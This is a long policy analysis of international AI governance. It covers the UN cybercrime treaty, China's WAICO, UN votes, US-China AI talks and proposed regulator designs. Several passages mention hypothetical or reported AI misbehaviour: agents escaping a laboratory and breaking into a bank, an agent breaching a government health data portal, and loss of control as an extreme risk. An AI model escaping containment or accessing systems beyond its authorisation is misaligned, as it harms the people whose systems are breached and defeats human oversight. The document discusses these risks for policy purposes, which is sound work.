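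The United States helped negotiate the treaty and voted to keep its safeguards, but faces strong opposition to it at home. Tennant reports that in January 2026 the United States was still reviewing its position and missed a meeting on how to run the treaty's conference.

Human Rights Watch's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Primed for Abuse* (2024) urged governments not to ratify the treaty, objecting that it requires broad surveillance powers and cooperation on crimes that have nothing to do with hacking. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-speech organisation, called Article 6 an important safeguard "in theory" but said the treaty lacked specific limits on the powers it creates. epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* adds that members cannot suspend a country that systematically violates human rights.

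Technology companies worried about secret demands for their customers' data and about prosecutions of security researchers, and the treaty's text gives them some reason to. A country can ask for its request for data to stay confidential. The treaty exempts authorised testing from its rules on hacking tools, but a researcher who looks for flaws without the system owner's permission may have no such protection. Countries can limit the crime of illegal access to people with dishonest intent, but they don't have to. The same gap could expose independent researchers who probe AI systems to prosecution, and an AI regulator would need their findings.

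The Western governments that signed the treaty argue that it is useful if members apply its safeguards. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) said the treaty could help the world fight cybercrime if they did. The United States belonged to this coalition of governments at the time, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal a year later. The EU maintains that the treaty is compatible with its laws and values.

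Signing would also give Western countries a say in how the treaty is applied. Forty other countries could bring it into force without them and would then make those decisions themselves. A country with good courts risks little by joining, since it can refuse abusive requests. But Western signatures do little for the people most at risk, whose data is in countries that won't refuse such requests.

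Tennant reports that members also failed to agree at the January meeting on rules for observers from civil society, business and universities. Western governments wanted to admit a wide range of observers. Russia, Iran and the African Group wanted strict vetting, and some countries wanted to restrict what observers could say about governments. The treaty's conference therefore has no agreed procedure.

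### China's proposed crime of AI misinformation

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution also provided for negotiations on a *protocol*, an additional treaty that could cover more crimes. Russia, China and others had pushed for this, according to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*. The first session is due in Vienna in January 2027.

China submitted its ideas for a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention in August 2026. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that one of them is a crime of intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also wants possible liability for companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using those services. Russia's draft is broader still and includes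 extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content.

The AI proposal is hard to reconcile with digital sovereignty. If each state may choose its own rules, China has no need to make other states punish false statements. China could reply that false information crosses borders, and that a state cannot protect its public if foreigners may lie to it freely. But other states could use the same argument to demand changes to what Chinese media publish abroad.

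Western governments responded by proposing tests for whether a new crime is needed. The UK would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Norway opposes creating a crime where technology doesn't change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers the whole exercise premature because nobody has yet tried out the convention.

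Fraud committed with AI would fail the British test for a new crime, since Article 13 already covers it. AI-generated political lies might pass, because no treaty requires countries to punish them, but many Western governments consider that gap deliberate.

### Face recognition at the ITU

Rules that affect rights can also come from little-noticed technical committees. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for face recognition and video monitoring. One draft described uses such as police checks on people in public places.

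ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. Companies do much of the drafting, and few human rights specialists have the time, money or access to take part. The proposals caused nothing like the split in Dubai, partly because no government had to sign a treaty.

Chinese companies were entitled to make these proposals, and Western companies also try to turn their own technology into standards. Specifying how accurately a camera must recognise a face does no harm in itself. But if the standard also lists uses, a government can present mass monitoring as normal international practice. An AI regulator would need a rule requiring its technical committees to send any text about using AI on people to a body where rights specialists can comment.

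### Political arrests through Interpol

Interpol, which links the police of 196 countries, has long had members that disagree about what counts as a crime. It issues *red notices*, which are requests to police worldwide to find and detain a wanted person pending extradition. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters.

Governments have used red notices against their critics anyway. China obtained one for Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, and Interpol deleted it in 2018. In July 2021 Morocco arrested another Uyghur, Idris Hasan, on a Chinese notice. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco held Hasan until February 2025. Russia and Turkey have also pursued political opponents through Interpol.

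Interpol has added checks since 2015. It does not normally allow notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. A task force of lawyers and police officers reviews requests for notices before Interpol publishes them. People can also complain to a commission that can order deletion. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol stopped Russia from sending wanted-person alerts directly to other members and began checking them first.

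These checks still miss cases, because reviewers depend heavily on what the requesting government tells them. But China, Russia and the Western democracies all remain members. They want help catching murderers and drug traffickers, and each decides for itself whether to arrest someone on a red notice.

### Why Dubai split and the cybercrime talks did not

Delegates voted on both occasions, so voting alone does not explain the difference. In Dubai the majority added a clause that the United States and its allies opposed. In the cybercrime talks the majority kept clauses that Russia opposed, but Russia still accepted the text. Russia had less reason to walk out because it was getting a UN treaty with wide cooperation on evidence and a second chance to add crimes.

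The countries that refused to sign in Dubai lost little, because the old telephone rules still applied and the internet worked without a treaty. Western governments had more to gain from a cybercrime treaty, since many online criminals operate from countries outside the Budapest Convention.

On AI, the United States is now closer to its position in Dubai. It has its own models and most of the world's computing power, so it can do without a regulator. To join one, it would need to gain something it cannot get alone, such as reliable tests of Chinese models for biological and cyber dangers. Otherwise, even a vague, non-binding clause on "harmful information" could make it leave, as the internet resolution helped to do in 2012.

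An AI regulator would also need strict rules for adding subjects later. Under the cybercrime treaty, members can adopt a protocol only once the treaty has 60 parties, and a protocol binds only the members that join it. If a simple majority of the AI regulator's members could add "false information" to the list of things its inspectors test for, a government that cares about free speech would have to assume before joining that the majority would eventually do so.

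## Would the governments join one body?

China, the United States and the EU are unlikely to join one AI regulator soon, judging by what they have done so far. China has founded an AI organisation that no G7 or EU country has joined, and the United States voted against a UN scientific panel that China and EU countries supported. But the United States and China have begun direct talks on AI, partly because each fears what the other's models might do.

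### China's own organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement there, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. A month later it had 38 signatories, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry still counted 38 founding members on 9 November (Yicai, 2026), so growth seems to have slowed or stopped.

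SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 of WAICO's members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the EU. India has not joined either, although its BRICS partners Brazil, Russia and South Africa have. The 37 countries have roughly 40% of the world's population, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites, and China accounts for the largest part of that share.

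WAICO's three European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. An analyst at CEIAS, a Central European think tank, calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe because it lends legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based rules. Serbia and Georgia are also candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act if they joined. For now, neither seems to see WAICO as a reason to give up its candidacy.

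Many governments probably joined WAICO for practical help. At the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and said China would install its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). If WAICO's other 37 members shared all the training places equally, each would get about 27 a year. Cambodia's prime minister asked for more, including access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's government told its public that joining would help narrow the country's technology gap (Zakon.kz, 2026). A government can want this help without having a view on how to regulate frontier models.

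### What WAICO can and cannot do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI and opens it to every state, with no test of a country's laws or politics. A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend.

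At least 26 of the 38 members would have to attend. If exactly 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, it would need 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. China therefore has no formal veto, though members that rely on it for training and technology might be reluctant to vote against it.

WAICO's members will pay contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses to share its costs among countries. WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's work. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund it.

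WAICO's functions include sharing good practice, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards". Magliveras describes no inspectors, penalties or duty to change national law, so WAICO isn't an international regulator in the sense used here. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice.

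It could still have influence through standards. A ministry in Laos that adopts a common format for AI services will find it easier to buy products that already use it. SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards by default, since most have little AI technology of their own. That seems likely for technical formats, because a poor country gains little by designing its own. Content rules are less likely to spread this way, because Brazil and South Africa have constitutions and courts that protect political speech.

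The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing, and Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

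### A map of fifteen AI bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far WAICO's aims differ from those of other bodies. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared fifteen AI institutions and documents. They gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much its founding text emphasises each of several principles, and combined five of these scores:

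orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that fully emphasised the first three principles and ignored the other two would score +3, and one that did the reverse would score −2. Each body also received a point for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or text | Orientation | Who can join | Formal machinery (out of 5) |
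|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | Any state | 1 |
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation | +1.0 | Any state | 3 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | Any state | 3 |
| Bletchley summit and declaration | −1.0 | Invited states | 2 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | States that share its values | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | EU members | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap. Apart from the 2023 Chinese initiative that led to WAICO, they found no body that was open to all states, set no political test and put development first. They think it will most likely become a group where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. In the UN General Assembly, 38 members would have about a fifth of the votes.

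The position is less empty than that suggests, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and scores +1.0. The result therefore depends partly on where the researchers draw the line. More importantly for a regulator, the formula subtracts safety from sovereignty as if a government had to choose between them. China wants both, and "safety and controllability" is one of the principles in the action plan it published when it proposed WAICO. The index would also give the same score, −1, to a body concerned only with biological weapons and one concerned only with privacy.

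The researchers acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they didn't test whether independent coders would agree. They examined fifteen of more than a hundred possible cases. The study dates from June 2026, before the signing, so it scores WAICO on China's stated plans for it. The founding agreement has since provided, at least on paper, for all five parts of the formal machinery.

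The study's three predictions have held up so far. WAICO's members are mostly developing countries, it set no political condition for joining, and its membership overlaps little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, which includes most rich democracies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Kenya also has ties to both sides, because it helped to found an international network of AI safety institutes with the United States, the EU and Britain in 2024.

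Scholars call a set of overlapping bodies like this, with no hierarchy among them, a *regime complex*. Governments can choose which body to work through, which helps a country like Kenya but also lets the United States and China each work mainly through the bodies that suit them.

### Votes at the UN

In 2024 China and the United States each co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI that the other had proposed. The American resolution, in March, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping poorer countries to develop AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, but neither was binding.

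In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies through Resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others that produces a summary but no rules. Both deal only with non-military AI.

American policy soon hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China and the EU's member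 states voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

That vote is significant because the panel only writes reports and can't regulate anyone, and two of its members are American. A government that objects to an advisory panel would probably be even less willing to accept inspectors from the same organisation. The United States also seems to object partly to the UN itself. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, including the climate panel that inspired the one on AI.

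But the United States stayed in the IAEA, ICAO and the ITU. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, conclude that the administration's record on international bodies is mixed and varies by subject. The bodies it has stayed in include several that inspect other countries or serve American industry. An AI body outside the UN that did either might have a better chance in Washington.

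The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Neither position covered how to check a dangerous model. The EU supports both UN bodies, but it has less need of the Dialogue to get binding rules because it already has its own.

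Guterres has tried to work with all sides. He attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, as summarised by Caixin Global, he asked for standards that countries would mutually recognise for testing models and identifying risks.

On 23 November 2026, in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN secretary-general went further and called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had opposed global regulation of AI. China's government has often said it wants a global framework under the UN, so it would find the call easier to welcome, but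 independent oversight would also cover Chinese laboratories.

A year is very short for this. Governments adopted the UN cybercrime treaty five years after voting to start work on it, and the IAEA began nearly four years after Eisenhower's speech proposing it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the work would also fall to a successor, who may have other priorities.

### A French initiative without the two largest powers

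President Macron of France has tried to build agreement outside the UN. At the summit he hosted in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is more concrete but has fewer supporters. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

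Companies were more willing to join the same agreement in May 2024, when 16 of them made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Companies may have had various reasons for refusing the Paris Call, which is also voluntary, but a text that covers neither Google nor any of the leading Chinese developers can't serve as the basis for a global system of incident reports.

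### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks failed mainly because each side came to complain about the other's conduct. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its technology. The two governments published no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

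In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to give that decision to software, and nobody can check whether they keep the promise. But both governments used the same words about a specific danger, which they had not done in Geneva.

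The United States and China resumed official talks on AI only in 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on an accelerating technology war. China agreed to these direct talks only two months after launching WAICO, which suggests that it does not expect its own organisation to settle AI issues with the United States.

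When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" he said they had agreed on. China's account, reported in a December column by Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both could be describing the same conversation, but neither includes a rule specific enough to tell whether a company or an army had broken it.

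Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement. Both countries had also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Bessent's spoken account alone is therefore weak evidence that China has accepted the commitment.

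Even so, these talks can cover topics that the multilateral bodies can't. WAICO and the two UN bodies all exclude military AI, so they have no say over an autonomous cyber weapon or a model that an army has trained. If the two governments want to discuss either, they have to do so with each other.

### Reasons to stay out

Both governments see AI as a race in which the leader will gain economic and military power. A limit on models could therefore favor one country over the other, depending on where it was set. If a treaty froze each country's AI computing power at its present level, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch AI's figures. Chinese officials would see that as a trap, because it would make the American lead permanent. If the treaty instead brought both countries down to China's level, the United States would have to switch off about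 six-sevenths of its chips, which no president would accept.

Export controls make the suspicion worse. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2024 it extended the restrictions to more types of chipmaking equipment and design software, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. American officials defend these controls as a way to keep powerful technology from China's army. Xi warned in July 2026 against "overstretching the national security concept". Each position makes sense from its own side's perspective, but a Chinese negotiator will find it hard to believe that a proposed safety limit is unrelated to the export controls.

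In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This showed that the United States might relax its export controls as part of a deal, but it weakened the claim that the controls were purely about security. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from relying on Nvidia, so an offer of American chips may not be enough to persuade China to join a regulator.

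The controls now cover models as well. Under an order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, an international inspector from China, or even from Britain, could not test an American model without a special exemption. Congress would be reluctant to grant one to a Chinese citizen.

American companies have a related fear about *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

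The two sides disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, US companies have a strong reason to keep Chinese inspectors away from their models.

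A safety test usually needs far fewer answers from a model than training a competitor does, so testing alone need not help competitors much. But the dispute over distillation has led each government to see the other's complaints about AI as commercial. A distilled model can also pick up many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a regulator that tested only the original would not catch this.

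The United States has also pressed other countries to choose a side. In December 2025 it founded Pax Silica, a group for securing supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group's declaration had 25 signatories. ChinaTechNews describes a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI. The draft tells them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warns against "duplicative initiatives".

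The letter was still an unsent draft in mid-August, and it named neither China nor WAICO. WAICO's open membership rule doesn't stop a country from joining both groups. But if Washington made its partners choose, a country like Kenya might have to give up either Chinese training or American technology. A global regulator would be harder to build if its potential members had already promised one side to stay out of the other's institutions.

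A willing president would also have to get a treaty through the US Senate, where it needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States and China both signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and neither has ratified it. The Senate voted it down in 1999. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can cancel them more easily. China's legislature has never voted down a treaty the leadership supported, so Beijing would face a greater risk than Washington that the other side would not follow through.

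The EU would be the easiest of the three to persuade in principle, since it already accepts binding rules for frontier models. But it has no reason to join a body whose standards are weaker than the AI Act's if its companies must follow the Act anyway. Magliveras gives this as a reason the EU will probably never join WAICO. The EU would have more to gain from a body that held American and Chinese developers to the same duties outside Europe. Its members would certainly argue about how much to give up on rights to get one.

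### Reasons to join

The clearest interest the two governments share is in preventing cyberattacks. American and Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, so a model that finds a flaw in it can endanger both countries. Both governments have seen this ability in their own companies' models, Anthropic's Mythos in the US and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in China. Once a model's weights are public, a criminal in either country can use it to attack targets in the other, and neither government can recall it.

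This interest has limits, because both countries have cyber forces that would like to use such models, and neither would tell the other about the software flaws its spies rely on. They could more easily agree to keep these abilities away from criminals, for instance by testing models before their developers release the weights.

Runaway agents create a different kind of risk, because one government could mistake an accident for an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face involved only American companies. But if an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into a Guangzhou bank's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses, and their government might suspect American intelligence. A quick and believable warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, even if the two governments trusted each other on nothing else.

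That is the purpose of the new incident channel, which has a Cold War precedent. In 1972, after several dangerous encounters between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their navies agreed on signals and safe distances and met every year to review what had gone wrong. Neither side had to reduce its fleet or share the other's view of the Cold War.

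China's record with such channels gives less reason for confidence. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to China's defence minister. A Chinese official who learned that a model had escaped might also hesitate to report it quickly, because that would mean admitting a failure to foreigners before the leadership had decided what to say. An American company might hesitate too, for fear of lawsuits and a fall in its share price.

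A regulator could also give each government something that talks can't. The United States would regularly see how Chinese laboratories test their models, instead of relying on spies and CAISI's tests of finished models. China would get a say in rules that Washington now imposes through export controls. It would also get inspection on equal terms, which it obtained from the IAEA and has long wanted in technology.

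Whether these gains are enough depends partly on how frightened the two leaderships are. They began talking seriously about AI only after it became clear that models could break into real systems. The Soviet Union and the United States likewise set up their first hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. An incident that harmed people in both countries could suddenly persuade both governments that a regulator was worth joining. It could also make them less willing to join, if each blamed the other and used the incident to justify developing AI faster.

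## Which design comes closest to holding both sides?

China, the United States and Europe could most easily accept a set of linked bodies with a US-China arrangement on catastrophic risks at the core. This design would be weaker than a single regulator and would do little for people rejected by biased hiring software. The alternatives are a regulator with common rules on every subject, a broad body whose members can opt out of rules on content and rights, and a body that deals only with catastrophic risks.

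### A regulator for everything

In 2024, France's national AI commission proposed something close to the broadest design. As Belfield recounts, it wanted a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. A regulator covering every subject would also need an assembly to adopt rules, a smaller council to apply them, inspectors, and a tribunal for disputes. It would first have to agree on what AI may say, how much bias is unlawful, and which abilities are too dangerous to release.

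The main attraction is that governments could trade concessions across subjects. For example, China might accept reports on biased software in return for advanced chips. But American negotiators can't offer to restrict political speech, because the First Amendment forbids it, and China seems very unlikely to trade access to its police databases for anything.

Voting would be a problem. If all 193 UN members joined with one vote each and rules needed a two-thirds majority, 129 countries could bind both the United States and China against their will. If rules needed unanimous support, the body would probably adopt very few.

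### A broad body with opt-outs

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a broad framework with separate annexes. One annex would set up common tests for frontier models, and the UN's scientific panel and national regulators would help develop those tests. Another would cover information, including safeguards for elections and duties for online platforms. A third would help countries share computing power and data, with a voluntary fund.

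If governments could sign the annexes separately, China could accept the ones on testing and computing power and refuse the one on elections. The United States could likewise refuse any text that conflicted with its Constitution. A conference of members would adopt the annexes, and a small staff would compare national reports. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed a modest first task of agreeing on shared terms and comparable risk categories before the 2027 Global Dialogue.

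The charter would have to list the subjects on which countries can't opt out. If a country could opt out of testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons, the body would fail at its most important job. With such testing mandatory, the body would be a regulator on a narrow set of subjects and mostly a forum on the rest.

Opt-outs also put the disagreement over free expression in writing, which governments might prefer to avoid. China would have to be listed as exempt from rules on free expression, and Western governments would have to defend a treaty that grants the exemption. A regulator whose founding treaty leaves out political speech would spare both sides that embarrassment.

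### A body for catastrophic risks only

Belfield's "IAEA for AI", written in 2024 and posted online in 2025, would set safeguards for frontier models, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. It would examine companies and data centres directly, unlike jurisdictional certification, which examines national regulators.

This International AI Agency would start small. Government testing institutes would compare their results on new models and turn the best methods into common safeguards. The agency would then check companies' published promises against independent findings. Inspections of data centres would come last, and might involve only checking randomly chosen chips for tampering.

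A Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's "NPT for AI", would back up the agency. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the best chips to any country that didn't meet its safeguards. Belfield thinks a register of these chips could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

But Belfield doesn't expect China to join at first. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, because of general hostility, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The chips agreement would offer China a way to buy hardware that the controls now block, but a group that excluded China would have written the rules, so this version would not hold both sides.

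Another proposal from 2025, made by Robinson and reported by Gomes, would begin with immediate talks between Washington and Beijing on a "Grand Bargain" and lead to an initial agency under the UN by 2028. That date looks very optimistic now that the United States has voted against even an advisory UN panel.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes halting progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

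Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per chip per day, 16 chips would reach the approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, that the United States would have to give up its lead, and that the agreement could create some openings for authoritarian control.

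*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that Belfield's proposal and similar ones depend on technology, such as meters inside chips, that is not yet reliable enough to enforce a treaty.

### The compact on extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a lighter version of the narrow design in Geneva in July 2026. Its paper, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks and rejects harmonising all AI rules. It names four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control.

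Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the compact's five parts:

- an accord that defines unacceptable uses
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering a risky system
- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent body must approve a release

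*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, suggests starting with models that were trained on roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

The compact also gives a role to countries that build no frontier models. Brazil or South Africa, for example, could set safety conditions for any AI system that a bank, hospital or ministry buys, without waiting for Washington or Beijing. According to ICT4Peace, one of the hosts of the launch, the heads of several humanitarian and arms control organisations and representatives of some African governments supported the report's recommendations at the event.

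The compact's weak point is its third risk, manipulation. ICT4Peace's launch note, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), says the minimum safeguards aim to prevent two "ultimate dangers": weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. The GCSP article extends the thresholds to all four risks, including manipulation. China could accept either version, but under the four-risk version it could argue that a chatbot discussing Tiananmen undermines social trust. The United States would have good reason to insist on the two-danger version, perhaps with cyberattacks added.

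### Linked bodies around a US-China core

Governments and experts have proposed different parts of the fourth design. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, recommended measures including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange and a global fund. It left open whether to create an international AI agency. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue.

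The core of this design would be the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, where every decision needs both governments to agree. Around it, the UN panel would assess evidence, technical committees would agree on formats, and the EU and the Council of Europe would keep their own rules on rights. WAICO could offer training to poorer countries.

China seems willing to work this way. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have the central role but also calls the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

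Liu Chong has proposed a starting point for the core. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, a Beijing think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security. Newspim, a Korean news agency, reports that Liu wants the two countries to agree on terms for AI risks before writing comprehensive rules. They would decide, for example, how much independent action by a model is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

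Liu considers fixed red lines hard to draw while the technology changes so fast, and prefers responses that become stricter as a risk grows. A hypothetical scale for biological weapons could look like this:

| Level | What testers find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gives novices no measurable help | Release as planned |
| 2 | It gives some help, but safeguards block it | Tell the other government and don't publish the weights |
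| 3 | It gives substantial help and safeguards fail | Delay any release |
| 4 | A more capable version is in training and the developer can't contain it | Stop training |

Under Liu's proposal, neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy. They would maintain this minimum of cooperation even if their rivalry worsened. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed to outsiders.

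The idea of slowing or stopping training goes further than anything China's government has offered, so Liu's proposal should not be read as official policy. Another CICIR researcher, Li Yan, is more open to red lines. Li suggests in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that they could be set through a multilateral framework, and that China and the United States could notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

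Some American experts would start with even less. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such talks.

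Even an incident channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. VOA also reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the US-China channel, so the channel would need a link to a wider exchange that can warn other countries.

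### One Chinese model under four designs

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a frontier model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and puts the weights online. A German firm builds hiring software on it, and people across the United States download it. The four designs would handle three problems with the model very differently:

| Problem | Rules on everything | Opt-outs | Catastrophic risks only | Linked bodies |
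|---|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses a question about Tiananmen | Has to decide whether this breaks a rule, and probably deadlocks | Records China's opt-out | No authority | No action by the core |
| It ranks job applicants unfairly | Applies one limit on bias | Measures bias, and each country sets its limit | No authority | National and European law applies |
| It gives real help with a pathogen | Can block release | Can require a test, with no opt-out | Can require a test and delay release | China has to delay release after a jointly agreed test |

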